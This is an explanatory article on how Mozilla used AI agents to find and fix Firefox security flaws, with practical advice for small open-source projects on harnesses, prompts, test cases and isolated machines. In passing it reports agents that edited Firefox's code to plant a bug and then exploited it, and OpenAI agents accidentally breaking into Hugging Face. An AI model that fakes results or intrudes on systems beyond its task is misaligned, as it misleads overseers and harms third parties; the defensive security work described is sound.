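# Mozilla's advice to open-source projects on finding and fixing their own security flaws with AI

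## How Mozilla came to audit Firefox with AI

Firefox is Mozilla's open-source web browser, so anyone can read its code, including potential attackers. Mozilla's engineers had experimented for a few years with using large language models to search that code for security flaws, and in the first months of 2026 they began doing it at scale. In April alone they shipped fixes for 423 security flaws, compared with about twenty in a normal month of 2025. On 7 May three of the engineers described the work in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Brian Grinstead is a distinguished engineer on Firefox, Christian Holler is a principal engineer and tech lead, and Frederik Braun manages the browser's application security team. Their post is partly a history and partly advice to other software developers, mainly to start now with whatever current model is available.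 Whether a project with one or two maintainers can follow that advice depends on the details of what Mozilla did.

### Bugs, fuzzers and sandboxes

A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit to do harm. NIST, the US standards agency, also includes weak procedures and controls in its glossary entry *vulnerability*, but here the word means a flaw in code.

Much of Firefox is old C++ code. Programmers manage memory by hand in C++, which makes room for memory-safety bugs, where a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. In one important kind, the use-after-free, a program frees a block of memory for reuse, but another part of the program keeps the old address and later uses it to access whatever the block now holds. MITRE's *CWE-416*, the entry for this mistake in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, includes an example only a few lines long: an error occurs, the code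 frees a piece of memory, and a later line passes that same memory to the error log. A use-after-free often crashes the program. It can also leak the block's new contents, and if an attacker manages to fill the block with their own data, the program may run the attacker's code. Browsers are highly exposed to this because web pages carry JavaScript programs, which give whoever writes a malicious page considerable control over what goes into memory and when.

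Until recently Mozilla's automated bug hunting relied mostly on fuzzing, which means feeding a program very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. A use-after-free that quietly reads stale data is harder to notice than a crash, and Mozilla's *Fuzzing*, a guide for its developers, stresses that the method only works if something signals that a problem has occurred. AddressSanitizer, a compiler tool, supplies such a signal by building a check into every read and write of memory. Mozilla credits it and related tools with finding more than 1,000 bugs. When a check fails, as Mozilla's *Address Sanitizer* explains, the program prints an error and exits. The input that set off the error then serves as a test case, an input or small program that makes the bug occur every time. Developers value test cases because, although they can sometimes work from a crash log alone, doing so is slow,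 and they never fix some of the bugs they cannot reproduce.

Fuzzers miss some bugs. Many file formats include a checksum, and a fuzzer that scrambles a file will almost never get the checksum right, so the program rejects the file before reaching the code worth testing. Mozilla's guide recommends a switch to turn such checks off. More broadly, some code is harder to fuzz than other code, as Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. The best human researchers find what fuzzers miss, largely by reasoning through the source, but there are few of them and the work is slow.

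Firefox's designers also assume that some bugs will get through. The code that handles a website therefore runs in a sandboxed content process, which has few privileges, and a trusted parent process handles what the content process isn't allowed to do. Mozilla's *Introducing Firefox's new Site Isolation Security Architecture* (2021) gives the example of saving a download. A content process cannot write to the disk, so it has to send the parent a request. An attacker who takes over a content process can do little with it, and needs another bug, called a sandbox escape, to get further into the machine.

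A language model by itself takes in text and returns text. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as reading a file or running a program, then uses the result to choose the next action. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and a way to test its guesses.

### Early trials and the reports from Anthropic

Mozilla's first experiments had no such loop. Over the past few years, its engineers asked models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 to look for vulnerabilities in high-risk parts of the code. Mozilla saw some promise in the answers, but they included too many false positives (reported flaws that aren't real) to use the method at scale. The engineers didn't give a false-positive rate. Asking a model to find a problem in some code takes a few seconds, but showing that a plausible answer is wrong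 can take an engineer far longer. Open-source maintainers already knew this because strangers had been sending them plausible but wrong reports written by AI.

Mozilla's use of AI to audit Firefox grew out of an attempt by Anthropic to measure a model. In late 2025, researchers at Anthropic noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 could solve nearly every task in CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how they then built a harder test from old Firefox CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of known security flaws. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of them, but those flaws might have been in its training data, which made the result hard to trust. The remedy was to ask the model to find unreported bugs in the current version of Firefox.

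Anthropic's team began with the JavaScript engine, which is fairly separate from the rest of the browser and runs untrusted code from every page a user visits. After twenty minutes, Claude reported a use-after-free bug. One researcher confirmed it on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox release, two more confirmed it after that, and the team filed it in Mozilla's bug tracker with a description and a patch that Claude had written. By then, Claude had produced fifty more distinct inputs that crashed the engine. A Mozilla researcher got in touch, and after some discussion Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without validating each one first.

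Over two weeks the effort covered nearly 6,000 C++ files and yielded 112 reports. Mozilla issued CVEs for 22 vulnerabilities and rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in Firefox in all of 2025. The other 90 reports described bugs that were not security vulnerabilities. Some were failures of the program's internal checks, which fuzzers also find, but Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* also mentions classes of logic error that fuzzers had not found before.

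Four in five reports did not describe a vulnerability, but Mozilla was still glad to have them. Most AI-written reports were getting a much worse reception at the time. Mozilla attributed the difference to the minimal test cases, which engineers could run to see the bug instead of arguing about whether it existed. The volume was still a strain. Grinstead told Axios, in *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI*, that Mozilla had mobilised much as it would for a security incident, with several engineering teams confirming the bugs and writing patches. Most of the fixes were released in Firefox 148 on 24 February. Axios also noted that Mozilla is well resourced compared with many open-source projects, which often have small teams and few security staff.

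### Mozilla's own harness, and then Mythos Preview

After fixing that first batch, Mozilla built its own harness on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. Mozilla had a big head start because it already produced AddressSanitizer builds of Firefox at least once a day, and its developers were used to receiving crashes found by machines. The new harness let the model write a test case, run it against the browser, and drop the idea if nothing happened, which had not been possible in the GPT-4 trials.

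Engineers started with small runs in which they had Claude Opus 4.6 look for sandbox escapes, watched it work in a terminal, and adjusted the prompts and logic as they went. Mozilla says that even at this stage the model found many previously unknown vulnerabilities that took complex reasoning about how Firefox's processes interact. Once the setup worked well, the engineers ran it on many temporary virtual machines at once, each searching one target file. They also built a pipeline around the harness that covered the whole process, from choosing what to scan to shipping the fix.

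Mozilla's system was therefore already running when it received an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Anthropic had not released the model to the public, but had restricted it to a handful of organisations under Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive work. On 21 April 2026, Holley announced that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities found in Mozilla's initial evaluation of the model. Holley wrote that for a target as well defended as Firefox, "just one such bug would have been red-alert in 2025".

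Holley said Mozilla had come across no category or complexity of vulnerability that humans can find and the model cannot. Holley also said an elite human researcher could have found every one of the bugs. By this account, the gain was in the number of bugs found, at a level of skill that had existed before but had been very scarce. Mozilla attributed it to the combination of better models and better harnessing.

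### What the April figures count

Mozilla shipped fixes for 423 security bugs in its April releases. Of these, 271 were announced for Firefox 150 and 41 came from outside reporters. Mozilla found the other 111 internally. Roughly a third of those were found by Mythos Preview but fixed in other releases, a third were found by other models in the same pipeline, and a third were found by other techniques such as fuzzing. Adding the first third to the 271 announced for Firefox 150, Mythos Preview found about 308 of the 423.

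The monthly figures come from a chart in Mozilla's May post, which the software developer Simon Willison transcribed (see Willison (2026), *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a blog note with the same title as Mozilla's post). In 2025 Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security bugs a month. Willison's values for that year total 258, and Mozilla fixed over 50% more than that in April 2026 alone. The rise had begun before April, with 25 fixes in January, 61 in February and 76 in March.

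The jump is real, but the chart probably makes it look a bit more sudden than it was, because it counts fixes in the month they shipped and Firefox 150 included the results of a whole evaluation. The pipeline also doesn't account for the whole jump. Without everything the models found through Mozilla's pipeline, about 78 fixes remain (the 41 from outside plus a third of the 111), which is still more than three times the monthly average for 2025. Mozilla had noticed a significant rise in outside reports over the preceding months, as had other projects.

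Mozilla's security advisories for Firefox 150 listed more bugs than the 271 it had announced. At the time, Mozilla grouped the bugs it found itself under shared CVEs, and Firefox 150 had three of these groups, with 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in total. The additional 45 came from fuzzing, manual inspection and other models. Someone counting CVEs would have seen only three entries for all 316. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) reported in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety vulnerability it finds internally. They also warned against using CVE counts to measure security, since vendors don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they discover themselves. A browser maker that finds hundreds of bugs and lists none will therefore look safer by this measure than one that lists them all.

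### What a high rating means

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger a high-rated flaw. A moderate flaw would be rated high if it didn't require the victim to take unusual and complicated steps first. Low-rated bugs are nuisances such as a harmless crash. Mozilla also has a critical rating, for flaws that are technically no different from high-rated ones but are already public or known to be used by attackers. None of the 271 bugs was rated critical, but that doesn't mean they were technically less severe.

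Mozilla's engineers generally do not build exploits to check whether an attacker could use a bug. If AddressSanitizer reports a use-after-free or an out-of-bounds memory access, they rate the bug high and assume that somebody could exploit it with enough effort. They do this because an analyst who declares a bug harmless may be wrong, and because the hours spent on the analysis could go into finding and fixing another bug. The policy is sensible for a defender, but it means that an unknown share of the 180 may be useless to any attacker.

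Even a bug that attackers can exploit is usually not enough to compromise Firefox. For example, exploiting a flaw in the part of the JavaScript engine that compiles code while a page runs gives an attacker control of one sandboxed process, tied to one site. The attacker still has to escape the sandbox and get past operating-system protections such as the random placement of programs in memory. Grinstead told Axios in March that a single vulnerability, even one with a high rating, "is not enough to hack Firefox".

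Anthropic had some evidence of how wide the gap was between finding a bug and exploiting it. Ben Asher and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the vulnerabilities it had found and asked it to write exploits that would read and write a file on the target machine. They ran the test several hundred times, for about $4,000, and the model succeeded with two of the bugs. Both exploits were crude and worked only in a test environment without the sandbox. The researchers did not expect the gap to last, and it has narrowed a great deal since. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Cyber model had developed 948 working exploits for flaws in the Linux kernel, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The kernel is a different target from a browser, but the result gives some support to Mozilla's practice of assuming that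 a memory error can be exploited.

### Twelve reports, opened early

Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix ships, because attackers could use them against people who have not yet updated. It released 12 of them early with the May post. The engineers called this a calculated decision, citing the extraordinary interest in the subject and the urgent need for other projects to act. They also hoped the depth and variety of the bugs would make their assessment of the models more believable to sceptics.

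The bugs are varied. One is a 20-year-old use-after-free in Firefox's handling of XSLT, a language for transforming documents. Nested calls to a lookup function make the browser rebuild a table and free the old copy while other code still holds an address inside it. Another can be triggered with little more than an HTML table of over 65,535 rows, which overflows a 16-bit field in the layout code. Fuzzers had missed it for years. Several are sandbox escapes, which fuzzers are notoriously bad at finding. One is hardly a bug in the ordinary sense, because it would matter only if the image decoder also had a flaw. It allowed a compromised content process to send the parent process a wallpaper image to decode. To find it, the model had to reason about which inputs the parent process should trust.

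Mozilla picked the 12 itself, in a selection it described as "somewhat arbitrary", so they are good evidence of what the pipeline could find but don't show how typical such finds were. In earlier years, human researchers had escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour, inside the parent process. Mozilla had responded by freezing prototypes by default, and the engineers reported that the harness logs showed the models trying the same route many times without success.

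In April, Holley wrote that the defects in software like Firefox are finite and that defenders "can finally find them all". The May post was more cautious, saying that they had not all been found yet. By November, Braun and Kerschbaumer reported that Mozilla was still finding and fixing security bugs with frontier models, and OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities, which Mozilla rated as high severity, according to EconoTimes. Some of these may be in code that Mozilla added after the spring, but 81 is still a lot to remain after more than half a year of scanning.

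## What the post tells other projects to do

The advice to other developers takes up only a few paragraphs near the end of Mozilla's May post. Grinstead, Holler and Braun address it to "anyone building software", and it comes to four points:

1. Start now, with a harness and a modern model.
2. Begin with very simple prompts, then observe what happens and iterate.
3. Keep the core instruction the same, however much tooling grows up around it: there is a bug in this part of the code, so find it and build a test case.
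4. Expect to be ready for new models as soon as they become available.

Projects can use a modern model other than Mythos Preview. Mozilla had already found serious bugs with models that anyone could pay to use. The engineers present being ready for new models as a benefit of following the rest of their advice, and as a reason to start early.

### What Mozilla did but did not recommend

Most of the post describes what Mozilla did for Firefox, and these practices are not recommendations to other projects. Mozilla supervised the early runs, reused fuzzing tools and ran searches in parallel. It also connected the findings to its normal process for security bugs, which includes removing duplicates, triage (deciding whether a report is real, new and urgent, and who should fix it) and shipping the fix. The engineers also planned to scan each new patch as it entered the code, and expected this to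 work at least as well as scanning whole files.

A small project, with one or a few maintainers and no dedicated security staff, can copy some of this at little expense. Watching an agent work takes only time, and a library with a few dozen files doesn't need a fleet of virtual machines. Scanning patches may suit a small project especially well, because the amount of scanning depends on how much code changes, not how much exists. Grinstead apparently agrees. jc-aiwiki's *mozilla firefox mythos security harness*, anonymous notes on an interview he gave in June, suggests that newer or smaller codebases scan individual commits instead of files. However, a project that scanned only new patches would miss its old bugs, and some of Mozilla's most striking finds were 15 or 20 years old.

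The fuzzing tools are harder to copy, and Grinstead has said that teams that had already invested in such tools are far ahead.

### Grinstead's later advice

The engineers told other projects to use a harness but didn't say where to get one. Grinstead explained that in the June interview on Claire Vo's podcast *How I AI*. The simplest option, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *How Claude Mythos found a 15-year-old bug in Mozilla Firefox*, is to run Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex with a single prompt. Both coding agents already include a harness that lets the model read files and run commands. Mozilla's first version was a script that did roughly this.

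The next step up is a software kit from the same companies, which lets a developer's own program control the agent and give it extra tools. Mozilla used Anthropic's. Grinstead recommended these kits over third-party frameworks, reasonably guessing that the companies train their models to work best with their own software. With such a kit, a developer can build a first harness in an afternoon, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *How to write AI agent loops in Claude Code and Codex*. That estimate presumably assumes that the project already builds and runs its tests from the command line.

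Grinstead also advised running more than one model and more than one harness, because attackers will use whatever works and different combinations find different bugs. This is sound advice for a browser, but a small project would pay for every extra run. It is also a little hard to combine with the advice to use the vendors' own kits. Mozilla's engineers say swapping models is trivial once the pipeline is in place, but a project that moves from Anthropic's kit to OpenAI's has to change its harness as well as its model. A project can limit this work by keeping its own tools separate from the harness, so that either kit can use them.

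### What other projects can reuse

The engineers distinguish between the harness, which finds bugs, and the pipeline, which also decides where to look and what to do with the results. They say other projects may be able to reuse a harness, but that a pipeline is "inherently project-specific" because it depends on each project's code, tools and ways of working. Mozilla built its own through a lot of trial and error, in close contact with the Firefox engineers who were receiving the bugs.

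Suppose two projects written in C both use Claude Code to look for memory errors. They could share the prompt and most of the setup. But one might take security reports through a private mailing list and release every six weeks, while the other has a public issue tracker and releases whenever its maintainer has time. They would need different ways of recognising duplicates, keeping findings private and releasing fixes.

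For a small project, the pipeline might be no more than a private list of findings and an evening a week to work through it. Mozilla had to arrange close contact between the people running the harness and the people fixing the bugs, which isn't necessary when one person does both. But a bug doesn't take less work just because the project is small, and there may be nobody to share that work with.

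Part of the harness is project-specific too, because it has to build the program and run test cases on it. Mozilla's released tools are an example. Vo (2026), in *How Mozilla Fixed 500 Security Bugs with Claude Mythos*, a write-up of the interview published on 21 June, pointed to an open-source package called fx-audit-mcp. PyPI's *fx-audit-mcp*, the package's page on a public index of Python software, lists ten tools. They let an agent build Firefox with AddressSanitizer, run a test case in the browser or in the JavaScript engine alone, learn whether it crashed, and look up earlier reports in Mozilla's bug tracker. The browser tool also ignores some common hangs at shutdown that would otherwise look like findings. Mozilla released the first version under the Mozilla Public License 2.0, which lets anyone use and change the code.

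The "mcp" in the name stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to language models. Harnesses from different vendors can therefore call the same tools, which makes it easier to change vendors.

Anyone can use the package as it is to look for bugs in Firefox, but maintainers of other projects mostly can't use it unchanged because the tools are built around Firefox, its components and its bug tracker. It is still a useful template. It suggests that the project-specific part of a harness can be as small as a few functions that build the program, run an input and report whether it crashed.

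The package doesn't include Mozilla's prompts, its method of ranking files, the verifier (a second agent that checks findings before a person sees them) or the rest of the pipeline. When Braun and Kerschbaumer summarised Mozilla's security work in November, they announced no further release. *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* describes a separate open-source scanner from Mozilla's 0DIN team, but that scanner tests whether people can manipulate AI systems and doesn't look for bugs in source code.

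### Will a project find bugs?

The engineers' first reason for starting now is an unqualified "You will find bugs". They argue that models found hundreds of bugs in Firefox even after decades of fuzzing, automated code analysis and human review, so less-tested software should have plenty. In March, Mozilla compared the situation to the early days of fuzzing and predicted "a substantial backlog of now-discoverable bugs across widely deployed software". Outside Firefox, Anthropic reported that Claude had found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in well-tested open-source software.

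This is convincing for large programs written in C or C++. It is less convincing for small projects, partly because Firefox is so big. Vo gives its size as tens of millions of lines. If we take 20 million as a low guess, the 271 bugs announced for Firefox 150 come to about one for every 74,000 lines. The real rate must be higher, since Mozilla scanned only selected parts of Firefox and didn't find everything. Less-tested software probably also has more bugs per line. But a carefully written library of 3,000 lines might well have no serious bugs. The case is also weaker for programs written in languages such as Python or Java, which mostly avoid memory errors, because many of Mozilla's finds were errors of that kind.

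"Bugs" also covers more than security flaws. Most of Anthropic's first reports to Mozilla described bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. A maintainer who follows the advice will very likely find a bug, but it may not be a security flaw.

Projects have reason to look for bugs now because attackers can search the same public code. Without that threat, a project could wait a year and find the same bugs with a better model, probably with less effort. The engineers allude to the threat when they call the current moment "a perilous one". The case for starting at once is strongest for software that attackers have some reason to care about, such as a small library that thousands of other programs depend on.

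### Will it be ready for new models?

The second reason is that starting early prepares a project for better models, as it did for Mozilla with Mythos Preview. But the benefit is only the time saved, and if a first harness takes an afternoon to build, as Grinstead suggests, a project that waits for the next model loses only an afternoon. Mozilla gained much more because its pipeline was far harder to build than a basic harness.

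A better reason for a small project to start early is to clear its backlog. Maintainers who have already fixed what today's models can find will have fewer findings to deal with at once when a stronger model comes out. They will also know which kinds of report tend to be wrong.

The promise also assumes that the project will get the new model, but some of the strongest models are restricted to approved users. Even Mozilla didn't always run them itself. OpenAI found the 81 further flaws with GPT-6 Cyber and, according to EconoTimes, also suggested fixes. Mozilla then needed to be able to check the reports and ship updates. A small project could easily end up in the same position, with strangers running the new model on its code before its maintainer can.

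### What the engineers left out

The engineers gave no figure for what the scanning cost, either in total or per bug. The cost matters because an agent can make many attempts before it finds anything. Vo describes one bug, in the code for the HTML legend element, that the agent triggered only on its fourteenth try. A maintainer paying for their own model use would want to know what fourteen tries cost and how often the agent tries that many times and finds nothing. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), a guide for maintainers from the Open Source Security Foundation published the same month, does treat cost as a limitation of AI tools. It also warns about inflated severity scores and covers how to disclose vulnerabilities responsibly.

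The engineers also offer little advice for projects without Mozilla's staff. More than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox fixes, and others triaged bugs, tested the patches and managed the releases. The engineers describe working long days for several months. But they don't discuss what a lone maintainer should do if a weekend of scanning finds thirty real bugs, or whether that person should scan more slowly to avoid building up a list of known, unfixed flaws.

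Another gap concerns software whose flaws don't cause crashes. Asking an agent to build a test case works well if the agent can check whether the test case succeeded. AddressSanitizer provides that check for memory errors in C and C++. Grinstead told Help Net Security in *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* that the pipeline filters out false positives very reliably "so long as you have a clearly defined success condition". Such a condition is a test, fixed in advance, of whether the agent found what it was asked to find. Grinstead added that memory errors are especially easy to validate. A flaw in a Python web application, however, might let one user read another's messages without causing a crash. The maintainer would need a different success condition, such as the agent logging in as one test user and retrieving a secret that belongs to another.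 Vo notes that most teams lack a crash signal as clear as Firefox's, so this gap affects a large share of the people the engineers were advising.

Finally, the engineers gave no advice on how to publish fixes safely. In an open-source project, a fix often appears in the public code before users receive it. During this delay, called the patch gap, an attacker can study the change to work out what was wrong. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download and run, used published fixes to build working attacks on six recent Firefox releases. About $1,000 of computing was enough to build an attack that could read the files on a user's machine once the user loaded a web page. Mozilla has released Firefox updates on a faster cycle since September. A small project that follows the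 advice and finds real bugs will have the same problem as soon as it commits its first fix, often with no control over when its users update.

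## How an agent searches for a bug and builds a test case

Mozilla's core instruction, to find the bug in this part of the code and build a test case, describes one run of an agent. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give a clear account of such a run in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, which Anthropic published a month before Mozilla's post. They put the project's source code and a working copy of the program in a container, a sealed-off environment that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The container had no connection to the internet or to other systems. They then started Claude Code with a paragraph of instructions that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program."

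After that, Claude usually worked without human intervention. In a typical run, it read the code, guessed where it might go wrong, and ran the program to test the guess. If the guess was wrong, Claude tried another, sometimes adding code to expose the program's internal values or stepping through it with a debugger. At the end of the run, Claude either stated that there was no bug or wrote a report with an input that exploited the bug and the steps to reproduce it. Each agent got a different file to focus on, because many copies with the same task would keep finding the same bug.

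Most runs probably find nothing. In a separate test, Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects, and it caused a crash in about 9% of them. Most of those crashes were of the least severe kinds.

### The prompt

Mozilla's engineers wrote in May that their first prompts were "not dissimilar" from some already public ones, which they linked to. They most likely meant the account by Carlini and colleagues, since both teams ran Claude Code on one file at a time with a few lines of instructions.

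Grinstead said in a June interview that Mozilla's prompt tells the agent "We know there's a security bug in this file", although Mozilla doesn't know that there is one. ChatPRD's *Build an AI Agentic Harness for Automated Security Bug Hunting*, a recipe based on that interview, calls the claim a "creative lie". It is meant to keep the agent from giving up early. The agent hasn't finished until a test case works, so it can't stop after one read-through and answer "no", as it could if the prompt asked whether there was a bug.

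The lie can lead the agent to cheat, because many files contain no bug that it could trigger, and cheating is then the only way to complete the task. Grinstead told Vo about agents that had edited Firefox's source code to create a vulnerability and then exploited it. This is one reason Mozilla has a second agent check the findings.

ChatPRD's sample prompt is a good model for a maintainer. In a few sentences, it gives the path of one file, the kind of bug to look for and the tool that runs a test case, and asks for the exact input that causes the crash. A longer prompt may not do better. Eugene Yan of Anthropic has spent several months helping security teams use Claude. In *Using LLMs to Secure Source Code* (2026), Yan recommended cutting prompts by about half with each big improvement in the models. Older models might need a list of the kinds of flaw to look for, while newer ones can work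 from a general instruction to find places where untrusted data enters trusted code.

### A table with too many rows

One of the 12 bugs that Mozilla made public early, the one in HTML tables, is simple enough to follow from the source code to the test case. A table cell can span several rows, and the page sets the number with an attribute called rowspan. In a bug report for WebKit, the engine behind Safari, a developer quoted the HTML standard as allowing values up to 65,534. Under the standard, a value of zero means that the cell covers all the remaining rows in its group.

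Firefox keeps a grid with an entry for each position in the table. Where a cell stretches down from above, the entry records how many rows up the cell begins. In Debian's copy of *celldata.h*, a source file from Firefox 149, this distance is stored in 16 bits, which can hold any number from 0 to 65,535. This is almost certainly the field Mozilla means, though its one-line description mentions only a 16-bit field in the layout code.

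Firefox's developers knew about the limit. Debian's *nsITableCellLayout.h*, another Firefox source file, caps rowspan at 65,534, with the comment "the cellmap can not handle more", so a page that asks for 70,000 rows gets 65,534. The cap used to be much lower, and Mozilla's *rowspan values are capped at 8190* records a discussion from about 14 years ago of raising it to around 65,535. But the cap doesn't restrict a rowspan of zero, which can stand for any number of rows.

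Suppose the first row of a table has a cell with rowspan=0, and a script keeps adding rows below it:

- In the first added row, the entry under that cell records a distance of 1, in the second a distance of 2, and so on.
- In the 65,535th, it records 65,535. In binary this is sixteen ones, which exactly fill the field.
- In the 65,536th, the distance is a one followed by sixteen zeros, which needs 17 bits. The function that stores it doesn't check the size, so the one spills into an unused neighbouring bit and the field holds only zeros.

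When Firefox reads the field back, it gets 0 instead of 65,536. Any code that uses this number to find where the cell begins will look in the current row, which is 65,536 rows below the correct one. In general, the field holds the remainder after dividing the true distance by 65,536.

The test case can be tiny, since it needs only a table, one attribute and a loop that adds rows. Fuzzers still missed the bug for years, probably because triggering it takes both a special value and an enormous table, and fuzzers mostly use small inputs, which run faster. An agent that reads the source doesn't have to find this combination by chance, because the size of the field, the cap and the comment together suggest trying a zero with a very long table.

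Carlini and colleagues described a similar bug, also missed by fuzzers, in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and counts them with a 32-bit number, but it stores the slice numbers in a table with 16 bits per entry, where 65,535 also means "no slice". Real videos have only a few slices per frame. If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 of them, the last one gets the number 65,535, so FFmpeg treats an empty position as part of that slice and writes outside the memory it should be using.

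### Fourteen tries

The bug in the legend element, which captions a group of form fields, takes more steps to trigger. According to jc-aiwiki, the test page adds an extra property to an element, removes the element from the page, and gets Firefox to run its cycle collector, which frees groups of objects that only refer to one another. Firefox then uses memory that it has already freed. Mozilla also mentions limits on how deeply function calls can nest. If the page gets one of these steps wrong, Firefox may not crash.

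The agent's first thirteen attempts failed, and the fourteenth crashed the browser. If Mozilla had limited each run to ten attempts, this one would have ended before the crash. Retries like these are more useful than asking a model the same question fourteen times, because the agent sees the result of each attempt before it writes the next. If a page doesn't crash, for example, the agent can check whether Firefox freed the element and, if not, look for whatever was still referencing it.

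Grinstead picked this example for an interview, so fourteen is probably more than usual. But he also said, according to Lenny's Newsletter, that people, unlike agents, lose mental energy over a long search. It makes sense for a maintainer to start with a limit of twenty or thirty attempts per file and lower it if later attempts never succeed.

### What a successful run produces

Mozilla's *Heap use-after-free in nsObjectLoadingContent::UnloadObject*, another of the 12 reports, shows what an engineer receives. It summarizes the cause, lists the affected lines of code, and explains in eleven steps how a web page gets from its first action to the misuse of memory. It also includes a severity rating and a suggested fix. The crash record and the test case, a file called test.html, are attached.

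The bug occurred when a page set an attribute to the value it already had. Firefox handled this case separately, without the safeguard that normally delays scripts until it is safe to run them. A script could therefore delete an object while Firefox was still working on it.

To make Firefox free the memory at a predictable moment, the test case uses a function that exists only in Mozilla's fuzzing builds. An engineer who received only the test case might have dismissed the bug for that reason. The report includes an argument that the bug doesn't depend on this function, and a commenter later agreed. Maintainers should therefore ask for a written explanation as well as a test case.

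Some bugs take more than a web page to trigger. The test case for one of the 12 imitated a malicious DNS server (DNS turns site names into network addresses) by intercepting Firefox's calls to the system's lookup functions. When an agent looks for a sandbox escape, Mozilla lets it change Firefox's code, as long as the changed code runs only in the sandboxed process. This simulates an attacker who has already taken over that process.

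### From a script to a toolkit

Mozilla's first script was about as simple as Anthropic's setup. According to jc-aiwiki, it prompted Claude Code to look for a memory-safety issue, read the file and analyse it. The script used Claude Code's -p option, which runs the agent without user interaction and can return output in a machine-readable format. OpenAI's Codex has a similar option. Grinstead said a developer could build this version in an hour.

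The later version, built with Anthropic's software kit, gives the agent roughly eight to twelve tools, including file search and tools like those in the fx-audit-mcp package. Claude Code can already do much of this by running commands, so the tools' main benefit is probably clear and consistent results. For example, according to PyPI, Mozilla's tool for testing the JavaScript engine reports a crash if the operating system has killed the program or the error output contains a report from AddressSanitizer or a related tool. It doesn't count an ordinary JavaScript error as a crash. Without such a rule, an agent might mistake a harmless error message for a crash, or miss a real crash in a long log.

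Carlini and colleagues used the simple setup to find bugs in some of the world's most heavily tested software, although they had a very strong model. A small project can also start with the simple setup and add a tool when the agent keeps getting the same step wrong.

### What a small project needs

A first version needs four things:

1. A script that builds the program from a clean copy of the source, with AddressSanitizer turned on if the code is C or C++.
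2. A command that runs the program on one input, stops it after a time limit, and reports whether it crashed.
3. A coding agent, such as Claude Code or Codex.
4. An isolated machine with no credentials on it.

Many projects already have the first, because they build and test every change automatically. The second takes a little more work for a library. A library has no program to run, so the maintainer or the agent has to write a small one that passes the input to it.

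Starting with a single function can help. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes how a researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to reproduce a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. With some guidance, the model wrote a fast fuzzer for one C function, which within seconds found the exact numbers that triggered the flaw. The model then built a second test that crashed a complete OpenBSD system in a virtual machine. Only this second test showed that the flaw could bring down a real system.

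For a web application, the second item is a running copy of the whole service. Yan's example is an imaginary order-lookup service with separate containers for the application, database and cache. The agent sends requests from outside the containers, as an attacker would. Yan warned that building a faithful copy of a real system is quite difficult, though it should be easier for a small application with one database.

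Before scanning anything, jc-aiwiki suggests that a maintainer plant a bug in one file and check that the agent finds it. If it doesn't, the build or the run command may be broken, which the maintainer might otherwise discover only after a week of empty results.

### Why the machine should be isolated

The agent runs code that it has just written, often to make something break. Yan advises running everything in a virtual machine that cannot send data out and has no cloud credentials, so that the agent can't leak data or change a live system. These risks are real. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Willison called the incident accidental in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*.

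A maintainer's own laptop is a particularly bad place to run the agent because it often holds the keys for publishing new versions of the software. An agent that misused or leaked those keys could harm everyone who uses the project, which would be worse than most of the bugs it might find.

Most small projects can't cut the machine off from the internet completely, because a coding agent that uses a hosted model has to send text to the vendor's servers. They can block all other connections and give the agent a key that works only for the model and has a low spending limit. Any libraries the build needs must then be in the container before the run starts. Yan also recommended starting every agent from the same container, with up-to-date libraries, because otherwise a model may report a bug that exists only in an old version of a library.

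### Where runs fail

Some runs fail because the build breaks. The agent may then spend most of its time trying to repair the build, or give up on testing and report a guess, leaving the maintainer with an untested report like those Mozilla got from GPT-4. Running the build script and one harmless input before each batch of runs is an easy way to prevent this.

Other runs produce a real crash in code that an attacker can't reach. PentesterLab (2026) described a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber on zlib, a widely used compression library. The model crashed one of zlib's functions, but then found that the crash required an unrealistic setup by the calling program. Mozilla mostly avoids this problem by requiring a web page as the test case, so the agent has to start where an attacker would. The equivalent for an image library would be an image file. ChatPRD recommends requiring a minimal test case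 that runs the vulnerable code.

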